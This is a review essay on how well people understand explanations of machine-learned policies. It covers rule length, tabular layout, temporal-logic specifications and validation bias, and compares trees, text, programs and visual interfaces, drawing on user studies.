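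To test plausibility, Fürnkranz and colleagues used learning algorithms to produce 158 pairs of rules, each with a shorter and a longer rule that applied to a similar number of cases. In one pair, the shorter rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise, and the longer rule was that it is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores. Online participants said which rule they found more plausible and how strongly, but they didn't have to apply either rule.

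The next table shows the correlation between preference and rule length, measured by Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means people tended to favour the longer rule. The last column comes from a second experiment with a stricter entry test.

| Topic | Pairs | Judgments | τ | τ after a test on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | not tested |
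| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | not tested |
| Edible and poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

People favoured longer rules for cities and mushrooms, and length made no significant difference for the other two topics. The mushroom result is the strongest, but it comes from only ten pairs of rules. Each pair was judged by 25 people, and Fürnkranz and colleagues treated the 250 judgments as separate data points, so a few odd pairs could have had a large influence. The rules in a pair also differed in content. Someone who prefers the four-condition mushroom rule may simply distrust a rule that relies on smell.

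Fürnkranz and colleagues suspected that some participants misread the word "and". In ordinary English, "she invited friends and colleagues" usually means that she invited both groups, not only colleagues who were also her friends. Someone who reads a rule this way will think that each extra condition makes it apply to more cases, when it makes it apply to fewer. For the second experiment, they added test questions in which one rule had conditions that could not all be true at once, and participants had to prefer the other rule.

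The share of people who failed the entry test rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and shrank for mushrooms. The stricter test probably also removed some careless participants, so we can't attribute the whole change to "and". The failure rates are still worrying for anyone explaining a policy to non-experts, because almost every readable policy uses "and". Fürnkranz and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the word is clearer between full statements than between categories. "The pump runs high when there is frost outside and the time is after 10 p.m." is therefore less likely to be misread than "the pump runs high on frosty days and at night".

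They also connect the preference for long rules with the *conjunction fallacy*. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people read a description of a woman called Linda that suggested she was an activist, and judged that she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The parallel with rules is imperfect, because adding a condition to the "if" part of a rule narrows the claim and can make it more accurate. Someone who trusts a longer rule more therefore isn't necessarily making a logical mistake.

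Prior knowledge might also affect how people judge longer models. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson, *User-oriented Assessment of Classification Model Understandability*, in which 100 students compared decision trees and rule sets. The students judged the larger models more understandable when the topic was labour, which the researchers expected them to know about, and the smaller ones more understandable when the topic was contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that the extra steps helped the students follow decisions on a familiar topic. That may be right, but the two topics could differ in other ways. The students also reported which model seemed easier to understand, and people can be wrong about that.

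A few studies measured what people could do with larger models. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that Huysmans and colleagues (2011) found that people answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently as models grew, although the pattern was weaker in parts of the study. But Lage and colleagues cite a small qualitative study by Kulesza and colleagues (2013), in which more complete explanations of a recommendation system helped people understand accurately how it worked. These findings are compatible, because a complete explanation can take longer to apply to one case and still help the reader understand the system better.

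A designer who asks users which explanation they prefer may choose the wrong one. Householders might like a one-line description of their heat pump because it is easy to read, or find a five-line description more convincing because it seems thorough. The designer still wouldn't know which description would help householders predict what the pump will do on a frosty night.

### The same rules in columns

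Reading a long list of rules involves a lot of searching. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *Visualizing Rule Sets*, tested how much layout affects this. They gave all participants the same 18 rules linking the levels of eight minerals in a person's body to the risk of an invented disease. No rule had more than three conditions. One group saw an ordinary text list, in which a mineral such as calcium could appear anywhere in a line. A second group saw the same text in a table with one column for each mineral. Two more groups saw the table with small coloured symbols, either in place of the words or alongside them.

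The researchers recruited 338 people and analysed the answers of 303. In the first task, participants read about someone with, for example, high calcium and had to name the most common prediction among the rules that fitted. This took a little over 40 seconds on average with the ordinary list. Participants were 18 seconds faster when the minerals were in columns, and also replacing the words with symbols made almost no difference. In the second task, participants looked at all the rules that predicted high risk and named the most common level of a mineral. Columns cut the time by 7 seconds, or by 11 with symbols. In both tasks, average accuracy with the new layouts was within 3 percentage points of accuracy with the ordinary list.

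The columns saved this time without removing any conditions, even though they take up more space than a plain list. In the 2019 alien experiment, eight extra lines slowed readers by 8 or 9 seconds. The tasks and participants differed, so we can't tell from these figures which effect is larger, but they do suggest that long lists take longer partly because readers have to search through them. If a rule set is slow to read, a designer could try columns before deleting rules, since deletion may also make the policy perform worse or the explanation less faithful.

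However, Yuan and colleagues used only one set of rules in the main test, so their experiment doesn't show whether columns help with five rules or would keep 100 manageable. The first task also fits columns especially well because readers must compare several rules. A policy normally returns one action for each state, and finding a single matching rule may involve less comparison.

The pilots for *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) suggested that a long passage can turn a comprehension test into a search for the right sentence, which is a further concern about tests that keep the rules on the screen. In one of their pilots, Yuan and colleagues used real health indicators, such as age and body mass index, and found that people could guess the answers with little attention to the rules, so they replaced the indicators with minerals.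 Similarly, an experienced plant operator might predict a controller's actions correctly even if the explanation is useless.

### From one decision to a policy

The results about lines, names and layout probably carry over to people reading a policy to work out one action. But many policies also involve arithmetic, which the alien and mineral rules did not. The Mountain Car policy, for example, compares three weighted sums. Lage and colleagues mention one relevant experiment, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2017), in which people found longer models of house prices harder to simulate accurately.

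A bigger difference is that a policy makes decisions repeatedly. If a reader predicts each action correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of getting ten in a row right is only about 60%. Small differences in accuracy, which the alien experiments could easily have missed, would matter much more over many decisions.

A recent economics experiment comes closer to this situation. In *Choosing Complexity* (2026), participants earned the full payment only if they followed an on-screen rule without a mistake and finished within 60 seconds. The paper took four rules from an earlier experiment by Oprea (2020). People made more mistakes with the more complex rules, both in that experiment, which had no time limit, and in the new pilot sessions. This suggests that complexity affects accuracy when one mistake ruins the result. But the participants were carrying out a rule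 themselves, which is a different job from monitoring a machine.

Repetition could also make a policy easier to understand, since an operator who uses it for months could learn where each rule is and what each name means. An extra line or a new term might then add very little difficulty. The alien experiments didn't test this, because they were designed to prevent this kind of learning.

Sometimes people have to work out a rule by watching the machine. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) tested how people infer rules in abstract puzzles, with 40 participants in one experiment and 220 in another, and found that performance was closely related to the complexity of the rule. Simpler behaviour may therefore be easier to learn by observation, but this evidence concerns the rule itself and is little guide to how long its written explanation should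 be.

A policy's actions also change the situations it faces later, as when a heat pump warms the house before dawn. A reader could apply every rule correctly and still not know whether the room will be warm by breakfast, because the rules don't describe how quickly the house loses heat. A shorter rule set wouldn't supply that information. None of the questions about aliens or minerals required reasoning about how actions affect later situations.

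### What a designer can infer about length

People who can already read logical rules probably answer each question somewhat faster when a list is cut from ten lines to two. The time saved may matter to an operator but be trivial for an auditor who isn't in a hurry. These experiments don't show a safe maximum, such as seven rules, and the alien studies couldn't have found one because each tested only three lengths.

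Shortening a policy with new terms is harder to justify, at least if readers don't know the terms and will meet each one only a few times. The evidence against this kind of shortening is fairly strong for invented terms and first-time readers. For terms that a profession already uses, the evidence is weak and may instead support it.

Length may be a poor guide to how easy an explanation in ordinary sentences is to understand. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) looked at real conversations with AI systems and found that longer responses were not consistently harder for people to understand. In conversations about finance, when the text was difficult to read, longer answers were associated with less misunderstanding, perhaps because they had room to explain the difficult parts. These were chat responses whose length was not randomized, so the finding is only suggestive for descriptions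 of policies.

No research group appears to have directly repeated the alien experiments since 2019, which is unfortunate because the effect of adding a line differed so much between the first study and the second. It is also unclear whether any of these effects would persist with practice. An experiment could give two groups of operators the same policy for several weeks, one group using a short version full of defined terms and the other a longer version written in plain conditions, and record how often each group correctly predicted the machine's next action on the first and last days.

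## Can people use a logical formula to check what a machine will do?

The rules about aliens and minerals concern a single moment, but people often want a machine to do something over a stretch of time, such as fetch a parcel and come back without going near the stairs. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for such requirements. Engineers use it to specify tasks for robots, and some researchers use it to describe what a trained policy does. In *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022) recorded agents fighting battles in the video game StarCraft II, grouped similar games and searched for temporal-logic formulas that fitted each group. They describe the results as understandable even to non-technical users.

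### Always, eventually and until

Most temporal formulas use four operators.

| Symbol | Word | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| G *p* | always | *p* holds at every moment from now on |
| F *p* | eventually | *p* holds at least once, now or later |
| X *p* | next | *p* holds at the next step |
| *p* U *q* | until | *q* holds at some point, and *p* holds at every moment before that |

*Signal temporal logic*, or STL, adds time bounds to the operators and lets predicates compare a measured quantity with a number. Suppose a warehouse robot starts at its dock and has to fetch a parcel from a shelf. Let *s*, *h* and *d* be its distances in metres from the stairs, the shelf and the dock. With ∧ for "and", its rule could be:

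G<sub>0–30</sub>(*s* > 2) ∧ F<sub>0–20</sub>(*h* < 1 ∧ F<sub>0–10</sub>(*d* < 1))

In English, the formula requires the robot to stay more than 2 metres from the stairs for the first 30 seconds. At some moment in the first 20 seconds, the robot must also be within 1 metre of the shelf, and no more than 10 seconds later it must be within 1 metre of the dock. The 10 seconds start when the robot is at the shelf, because the "eventually" for the dock is inside the "eventually" for the shelf.

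Here is a rule that looks almost the same:

G<sub>0–30</sub>(*s* > 2) ∧ F<sub>0–20</sub>(*h* < 1) ∧ F<sub>0–30</sub>(*d* < 1)

The robot must stay away from the stairs, reach the shelf within 20 seconds, and be at the dock at some point in the first 30 seconds. It starts at the dock, so it meets the last requirement at second 0 and can drive to the shelf and stay there, even though the requirements sound like the same errand.

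A decision tree names one action for each state, while a temporal formula normally just separates permitted runs of the machine from forbidden ones, and it may permit many different runs. Engineers therefore distinguish *verification*, which is checking whether the machine obeys the formula, from *validation*, which is checking whether obeying the formula would give people what they want. A computer can often do the verification. It would correctly report that a robot parked at the shelf obeys the second rule, but somebody who knows what the robot is for has to notice that the rule is wrong.

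### Checking a single decision

Checking one action in one situation is easier and takes only "and", "or" and "not". Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, tested how well people do this. They built agents for highway driving, emergency triage and chopsticks, a hand game where players add up fingers. They used Hayes and Shah's method to explain when each agent took each action, then rewrote the explanations in logically equivalent forms. For example, the boiler rule "(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)" is equivalent to "(A or B) and (A or C) and (B or C)". Some versions nested the conditions more deeply, and others negated a whole group, as in "none of B or C" instead of "not B and not C".

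The researchers recruited 25 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and each answered 60 questions. For each question, participants saw a situation and an explanation, written in English as an indented list, and worked out whether the agent would take a given action. The researchers designed some agents to behave badly. One driving agent merged left when there was a vehicle to its left, so participants had to read the explanation instead of relying on common sense.

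Participants answered correctly 92.6% of the time and took an average of 32.5 seconds per question. The table shows which features of an explanation had a statistically significant effect.

| Feature | Accuracy | Time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain (driving, triage or chopsticks) | yes | yes | yes |
| Size of the formula | no | yes | yes |
| Negated groups, such as "none of" | yes | no | no |
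| Or-of-ands form | no | no | no |
| And-of-ors form | no | no | no |

Booth and colleagues found no sign that the or-of-ands form helped, although researchers often assume it is the easiest to read, which is why Hayes and Shah chose it. Of three more technical properties they tested, one made people slower, one made them more confident and one had no significant effect. The domain mattered far more, and most participants (17 of 25) called chopsticks the hardest. Some blamed the arithmetic or the need to keep track of which left hand was whose.

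The statistical evidence on negated groups is weak. The p-value was 0.046, and the researchers ran 24 such tests with a threshold of 0.05, so about one would pass by chance even if nothing had any effect. But 23 of the 25 participants said afterwards that "none of" was hard. The researchers had expected it to cause no trouble, since English has the familiar word "nor". Participants kept naming it even after the researchers stopped offering it as an example in the interviews.

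The finding that form matters little is also limited to forms short enough to read. The researchers dropped two others after pilot studies because the formulas were so long that people refused to read them. A designer probably has some freedom to choose among the shorter forms, and avoiding "none of" is a sensible precaution.

### Checking every permitted plan

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, gave 62 adults the much harder job of validating STL specifications for a game of capture the flag. They ran the study because they had found 25 papers that claimed that temporal logic was interpretable, none of which had tested the claim on people other than its authors. Some participants were volunteers from the general public, and others came from research groups that work on formal methods, the use of logic to specify and check systems.

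The game took place on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it back to its home region while avoiding any red agents, which never moved. Each participant saw 30 cases, drawn at random from 60, with a starting position and a specification for blue's plans. There were three possible answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins the game.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
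- It is invalid, because it allows a plan with which blue loses.

The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols and were two to four levels deep. Participants saw some as raw formulas, some as English text with one condition per line, indented to show nesting, and some as decision trees. Before the test, they learned the rules and the notation and did practice questions with feedback. They earned $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer, and the highest scorer received a $25 bonus.

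The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing at random among the three answers would give about 33%, so the participants clearly learned something from the specifications. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time without reading them could expect to score 50%.

The scoring may be a little harsh. Participants who saw that a specification was invalid but picked the wrong reason presumably got no credit, although for many purposes seeing that it is invalid is what matters.

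### Approval and confidence

Participants usually recognised valid specifications, and this result was statistically significant. But they were significantly more likely to be wrong than right about specifications that allowed blue to lose, and this effect was larger. An inspector with this bias would approve many rules that should be rejected.

Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, but a specification is valid only if every permitted plan wins. In the warehouse, a reader of the second rule would probably picture the robot fetching the parcel and driving home. The rule allows that, so the reader approves it without considering that the robot could also stay at the shelf. The researchers also cite older psychological work showing that people take longer to process negative information and may avoid the effort.

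People who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was modest (0.279 on a scale from −1 to 1), and scores varied a lot even among the 13 who rated themselves familiar with the subject. Those 13 were also very confident, with no detectable drop in confidence when they were wrong. The other 49 were slightly less confident in their wrong answers, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. A manager therefore couldn't use an expert's confidence to decide which approvals to check again.

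The format had no significant effect on accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English text and several said it helped to see the meaning of the symbols. This suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle. Even in plain English, the reader has to search for a plan that obeys every line but still loses.

### Does size matter?

The results on formula size conflict less than they seem to. Booth and colleagues found that people took longer with larger formulas and were less sure of their answers, but size had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.946). Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of size or depth on accuracy either. In the alien experiments, too, complexity mostly slowed people down.

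Longer specifications may still cause mistakes that neither experiment could detect. In the earlier study, 92.6% of answers were correct, which left little room for accuracy to vary. The capture-the-flag specifications varied fairly little in size, and accuracy did fall slightly as they got larger. Siu and colleagues think other difficulties may have hidden the effect.

The task may also weaken the link between a formula's size and its difficulty. More conditions mean more work for a reader judging one action, who has to work through them. But a reader validating a specification has to think about all the runs it permits, and an extra condition joined by "and" can only rule runs out. Adding "and the robot is at the dock at second 30" to the faulty warehouse rule makes it longer but closes the loophole, so the rule may become easier to validate.

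### Misread operators

Some readers make mistakes earlier, because they misunderstand the operators. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a roboticist made a mistake while explaining temporal logic at a research talk and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They collected questions and common errors from a class of 90 students, then asked three more groups to translate short formulas to and from English. The formulas were mostly about a panel with red, green and blue lights.

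| Group | People | Wrong, formula to English | Wrong, English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Students, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |

Several misreadings came up repeatedly:

- "Red until green" requires the green light to come on at some point. About half of the 57 students missed this. Others thought that red has to go off when green comes on, which the formula doesn't require.
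- "If red is on, then red is on three steps later" applies only to the first moment unless "always" comes before it. Many people read it as "whenever red is on".
- "Eventually, red is on and then stays off for good" allows red to flash several times first. Four researchers wrote a formula like this to say that red is on exactly once.

The operators' English names caused mistakes too. In the students' software, the "next" operator was called "after" and applied to a single statement. Some students put it between two statements, as in ordinary English, and the software accepted the formula but gave it a different meaning. The instructor later renamed the operator "next_state", which seems to have helped.

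These error rates probably overstate how often people misread ordinary formulas, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had already produced mistakes. The researchers did better than the students, which suggests that experience helps, but each researcher answered only three questions about reading formulas.

In another part of the study, people saw a formula and one sequence of lights and said whether the sequence satisfied it. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found that people did much better than in their own experiment. Correct answers significantly outnumbered incorrect ones in every comparison except one, which involved sequences that broke the formula. They liken this exception to the approval bias they reported. The higher scores make sense, because these participants had studied temporal logic, had only two options and judged one run instead of all possible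 runs.

### Showing your work

Making readers explore what a rule allows might keep them from approving it too soon. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in a follow-up with 55 people and a simpler game. A blue robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red opponent, and each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. The specifications were longer than before, at 43 to 97 symbols, and spelled out "always" and "eventually" as words.

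One group only had to answer "valid" or "invalid". The other two first had to draw paths that obeyed the specification. They needed three winning paths before answering "valid", or one losing path before answering "invalid". In one of these two groups, the software rejected any path that broke the specification.

| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% | 20 minutes |
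| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences in accuracy between them were not significant. Each group had only 13 to 15 people after the researchers excluded eight who had given up. A rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads gives a range of −6 to +16 percentage points for the benefit of drawing with feedback. Drawing could therefore help quite a lot, but this experiment gives little reason to expect it to make people reliable.

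When a specification was invalid, people who answered incorrectly were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They understood the rule well enough to follow it, but three successful examples didn't lead them to a path that obeyed the rule and still lost. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications, so the experiment didn't clearly reproduce the approval bias. Size, depth and familiarity with formal methods also had no significant effect, although only seven participants rated their familiarity above the middle of the scale.

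Hurley and colleagues also deliberately made the vocabulary hard by writing specifications about fixed areas of the grid. They note that a specification such as "eventually the distance from the goal is 0, and always the distance from the opponent is more than 2" would have made the task trivial. Their result therefore applies to low-level descriptions of where the robot may go. A designer who supplies predicates that match the user's concerns might get much better results from the same logic.

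People can use temporal logic more successfully when the task is smaller. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants with no training in logic used an interface called ASQ-IT, which turned their choices into temporal-logic queries about an agent's behaviour on a road. Participants could generally match queries to descriptions of behaviour, and they improved with practice. But some ignored the constraints on what the agent did along the way, and some confused being behind another car with having one behind them. Recognising which behaviour a query describes is also much easier than finding every way a rule could go wrong.

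The overconfidence may extend beyond temporal logic. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which 86 participants judged, poorly and with too much confidence, formal statements about what a short piece of code should guarantee. Some statements came with an English comment of varying quality.

### The case for formal statements

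Formal logic is still useful to engineers because English is often ambiguous where a formula is not. *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs* (2025) gives a safety requirement for a car's automatic transmission: for the next 27 time units, whenever the speed is above 50, the engine speed should be below 3,000 "in three time units". The quoted phrase could mean at some point within three units or exactly three units later. A formula has to specify one or the other, and a computer can then check it.

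Machine checking is useful even when nobody reads the formula closely. *SPECOLA* (2026) is a tool that scores simulated robot runs against STL specifications. It can report a *robustness* score, which measures by how much a run meets or violates the specification, instead of a pass or fail. For the rule "always stay more than 2 metres from the stairs", a run scores 0.3 if its closest approach is 2.3 metres and −0.2 if its closest approach is 1.8 metres. Researchers with hundreds of runs can use the scores to choose which ones to watch.

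A planner can also generate behaviour from a formula. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that translates a spoken or written instruction into temporal logic and plans a robot's actions from it. The robot's actions are guaranteed to be right only according to the translated formula, so people still need to check the translation. Amster and Baker (2026) address this gap between the formula and what its author meant with a tool, *claimcheck*. One language model translates a formula back into English without seeing the original requirement, and another judges whether the two English versions mean the same thing. This might catch a bad translation, but it can't catch a requirement that was already wrong.

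Even if formulas are meant only for experts, the evidence so far doesn't show that experts can use them to validate a machine's behaviour reliably, and it gives a reason to distrust their confidence. Siu and colleagues accept that experts seldom validate specifications by hand, so their participants may have had the wrong kind of practice. They describe earlier experiments by Rick Vinter with users of Z, another specification language, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Experts with years of practice on one machine may well do better than anyone in these experiments.

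### Better presentation and training

Siu and colleagues suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, instead of whether a given one is valid. A reader who sees the two warehouse rules side by side has to ask why they differ, and can't simply approve both. They also suggest showing example runs next to the specification.

Some tools already generate examples. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which lets a user write a formula, see runs that illustrate its meaning, and revise it. The researchers found it useful for their own work, which is encouraging but isn't a test on other people. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes timeline pictures, along with explanations that link each part of a formula to the English requirement. In *Active Learning of Temporal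 Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), people label example runs and answer questions in ordinary language, and an algorithm works out the formula, so they don't read formulas themselves. The paper leaves a study with human users for future work.

A few examples of ordinary success could strengthen the bias towards approval. Hurley and colleagues propose showing edge cases, which a program could find by looking for varied runs that only just satisfy the specification. This would help with a robot that passes 2.01 metres from the stairs, but it might miss the robot parked at the shelf, which can satisfy the faulty rule by a wide margin. To find that run, the program would need information about what the user wanted, or would have to show runs that end in different places.

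Training could focus on finding failures. Both research teams point to professions that look for broken rules or loopholes, such as auditors, compliance officers and lawyers, and suggest testing whether those skills carry over. Hurley and colleagues also recommend training over several sessions, because their own training lasted less than an hour for most people. A useful first experiment would teach one group to look for a losing run before considering a winning one, then compare how many bad specifications that group and an untrained group approve.

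## Which formats help people read a policy: trees, programs, plain English or pictures?

Siu and colleagues asked people to validate temporal-logic specifications presented in symbols, in English or as a tree, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the formats. Format seems to matter more when people have to predict what an agent will do next. The best format depends on the reader, though, and people don't always prefer the one that helps them give the most correct answers. Formats are also hard to compare fairly, because changing the format often changes how much information the explanation contains.

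### One driving policy in four formats

Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, kept the content nearly constant. They used a simulated car on a three-lane highway and a small decision tree, at most four levels deep, that was the car's actual policy. Each participant saw the policy in one of four formats. An invented rule shows how they differ:

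- *Tree:* a diagram that asks whether the car ahead is close and, if so, whether the left lane is free.
- *Text:* "If I get near the car in front I pass it on the left as long as there's room, otherwise I slow down, and when the road is clear I speed up."
- *Modified text:* the same description in simpler language, indented to make it easier to follow.
- *Program:* the same tests as nested "if" and "else" statements.

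The researchers recruited 231 people on Mechanical Turk, with varying experience of computer science. Participants watched a one-minute video of the car, then four eight-second clips. For each clip, they predicted what the car would do next by choosing from five options, and rated their confidence. They then repeated the task with the explanation in front of them.

People with the tree got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people with the modified text, and 1.1 more than people with the original text. Both differences are estimates from a regression model, and both were statistically significant. Tambwekar and colleagues don't report the average number of correct answers for each format, so we don't know whether people with the tree usually got four predictions right or only two.

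They also calculated how much each person improved once the explanation appeared. Each correct answer added the person's confidence rating, from 0.2 to 1, to their score, and each wrong answer subtracted it. The improvement was the score with the explanation minus the score without it, so it could range from −8 to 8. On this measure, the tree beat the modified text by 2.5 points and the program did so by 1.4. But the measure mixes accuracy with self-reported confidence. Someone who got all four predictions right both times, and whose confidence rose from 0.6 to 1, would gain 1.6 points without predicting any more accurately.

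Computer science experience made a large difference. Tambwekar and colleagues report that people with little of it scored higher on prediction with the modified text than with the tree (by 2.2 points) or the program (by 1.4). But these figures come from a test of whether experience changes the effect of the format, so they may only measure how much the tree's advantage shrinks for such readers. In that case, the tree's lead would fall from 2.5 points to about 0.4, and beginners would do about equally well with the tree or the text. We can't tell which interpretation is right without the average scores for each group.

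The experiment also used only one policy and one person's description of it, and a clearer writer might have closed part of the gap. Whether people described themselves as visual or verbal learners had no significant effect, so asking them is probably a poor way to choose a format.

### Preferred formats

Participants in the same experiment rated the modified text as significantly more useful than the tree or the program, although they made better predictions with the tree. They rated the program as harder to use than each of the other three formats, and were more willing to use the modified text than the program. One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task. The text's advantage in usefulness over the program was smaller among people with more computer science experience.

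Ratings can also depend on things unrelated to the explanation. The introductory video ended with the car crashing in half the conditions and reaching the finish line in the other half, although the policy was the same in both. People who saw the car succeed had a significantly better attitude afterwards, but they didn't make significantly better predictions.

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, found a similar gap between performance and ratings in the first of two experiments. They summarised the behaviour of a team of robots, each of which has its own policy and sees only its surroundings. Their summary covers the whole team, with a table of which robots do which tasks and a list of which tasks must come before others. An older approach draws a separate flowchart for each robot and highlights the tasks that robot is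 most likely to do.

Giving each robot its own flowchart can mislead people about how the robots work together. Suppose that in 40% of runs, robot 1 fights a fire while robot 2 rescues a victim. In another 40% they swap jobs, and in the remaining 20% they both fight the fire. Each robot fights the fire in 60% of runs, so both flowcharts show firefighting as the robot's most common job. A reader would probably conclude that the robots usually fight the fire together, though they do so in only 20% of runs.

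Twenty people recruited through university mailing lists used both kinds of summary. They answered questions such as which robots were most likely to do a task and whether one task always had to come before another. On average, they answered 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the team summary and 3.1 with the flowcharts, a significant difference, and took about as long with each. They also rated the summaries on seven qualities, including understanding, satisfaction and trustworthiness, but the team summary scored significantly higher only on completeness. This is surprising because participants had already learned how accurate their answers were when they gave their ratings. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people may have liked the flowcharts because the layout was familiar. The experiment could also have missed small differences in the ratings because it had only 20 participants.

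These results are another reason not to choose an explanation just by asking people which one they prefer. The 2024 paper on INTERPRETER, a method for turning trained networks into readable tree-like programs, reports such a poll. The researchers asked 19 AI experts which policy looked most interpretable and told them they didn't need to read carefully. A poll like this measures experts' first impressions rather than how accurately they could predict or correct each policy, and it offers little guidance about readers who don't work in AI.

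### Pictures against long text

Some text is so long that people stop reading it. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, compared a visual interface called PolicyExplainer with written answers from Hayes and Shah's method. PolicyExplainer fits a decision tree to an agent's policy and uses it to answer three types of question:

- *Why did the agent do this?* It shows the conditions on the path that leads to the action.
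- *Why didn't it do something else?* It finds the most similar state in which the agent would take the other action, and shows both sets of conditions together.
- *When does it do this?* It shows the three paths to the action that cover the most states.

The interface draws each relevant feature as a labelled line and runs a coloured band through the conditions that lead to the action. The trees agreed with the agents' policies at least 99% of the time, so the pictures were nearly always accurate.

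Ten graduate students in computer science, with little or no experience with reinforcement learning, used both interfaces. The agent was a taxi that picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. Participants said when they thought they understood each explanation.

| Question | Pictures, average seconds | Text, average seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | 39.7 | 97.8 |
| Why not? | 58.5 | 86.9 |
| When? | 56.2 | 55.8 |

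The times for text include only the explanations that people finished. Some participants gave up on the text for every type of question because it was too long and hard to follow, so the table probably understates the text's disadvantage. All ten participants preferred the pictures. They all rated the pictures 6 or 7 out of 7 for ease of understanding, and nobody rated the text above 5.

However, Mishra and colleagues didn't check whether participants had understood the explanations correctly. A participant who misread a picture after 20 seconds and felt satisfied would have improved the average time. Although these students found the pictures easier to use, the study can't show whether the pictures helped them predict the taxi's behaviour.

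The visual and text explanations also differed in content. Hayes and Shah's method lists all the conditions under which the agent takes an action, while PolicyExplainer shows one path, or the three most common ones. Participants could also use other parts of the visual interface, such as a view of where the taxi would go next. An English sentence describing the same single path might have been just as easy to use. The text may have failed mainly because it contained too much.

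The second experiment by Boggess and colleagues shows that an explanation's content can matter a lot even when the format stays the same. They gave 21 people written answers to questions about a team of robots, along with maps. One version applied Hayes and Shah's method to each robot separately and merged the results. The other covered the whole team and included uncertain conditions, such as "task B may need to be completed". People made significantly more correct predictions with the second version for all three types of question, and this time they also gave it higher scores on all seven ratings.

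Both versions were in English, so the improvement came from the difference in content. The first version left out uncertain conditions entirely, so even a careful reader may have lacked the information to predict what the robots might do. The experiment provides strong evidence that the extra information was useful, but little evidence about whether English is a good format for it.

People may still need some words alongside pictures. Three HIV and vaccine researchers with no technical knowledge of reinforcement learning used PolicyExplainer to explore an agent that recommends HIV drugs. They decided what to look at, and an expert operated the interface for them. All three found it easy to use and understand, but one thought more written notes would make it "easier for us who don't know computer science". The operator's help may have hidden difficulties they would have had alone.

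### Pictures of single decisions

Other pictures show what influenced one decision rather than the policy's rules, so people have to infer the general pattern. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested two kinds.

A *saliency map* highlights the parts of the agent's input that most affect its estimates of future reward. To make one, the researchers changed one property of an object in the game, such as its health, and recalculated the estimate. The more the estimate changed, the brighter the object appeared on the map. *Reward bars* break down the agent's estimate of future reward by source. For example, if the agent expected an attack on a fort to earn 120 points for damaging enemies and lose 30 for harming friends, it would value the attack at 90.

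The researchers recruited 124 students who weren't studying computer science and had never taken an AI course, although 78% had played at least ten hours of similar strategy games. Participants followed an agent through 14 decisions in a simple war game, where each decision was which target to attack in one of four areas of the map. They predicted the target before seeing what the agent did. One group saw only the result, while the others also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both. At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

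Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. The evidence was stronger for reward bars than for saliency maps. When Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who hadn't, the difference was significant (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

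Reward bars also revealed a mistake that was hard to see in the agent's behaviour. The agent expected heavy penalties for harming its friends, even though it never attacked them if it had another choice. It had learned its estimates during training, when it sometimes attacked at random, and the estimates still allowed for those random attacks. All eight participants who noticed the mistake had seen reward bars. Half the groups saw the bars, so if the bars had made no difference, the chance of this would be about 0.4%.

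There is weak evidence that saliency maps helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Ten of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen the maps, but a split at least that favourable would occur about 15% of the time by chance.

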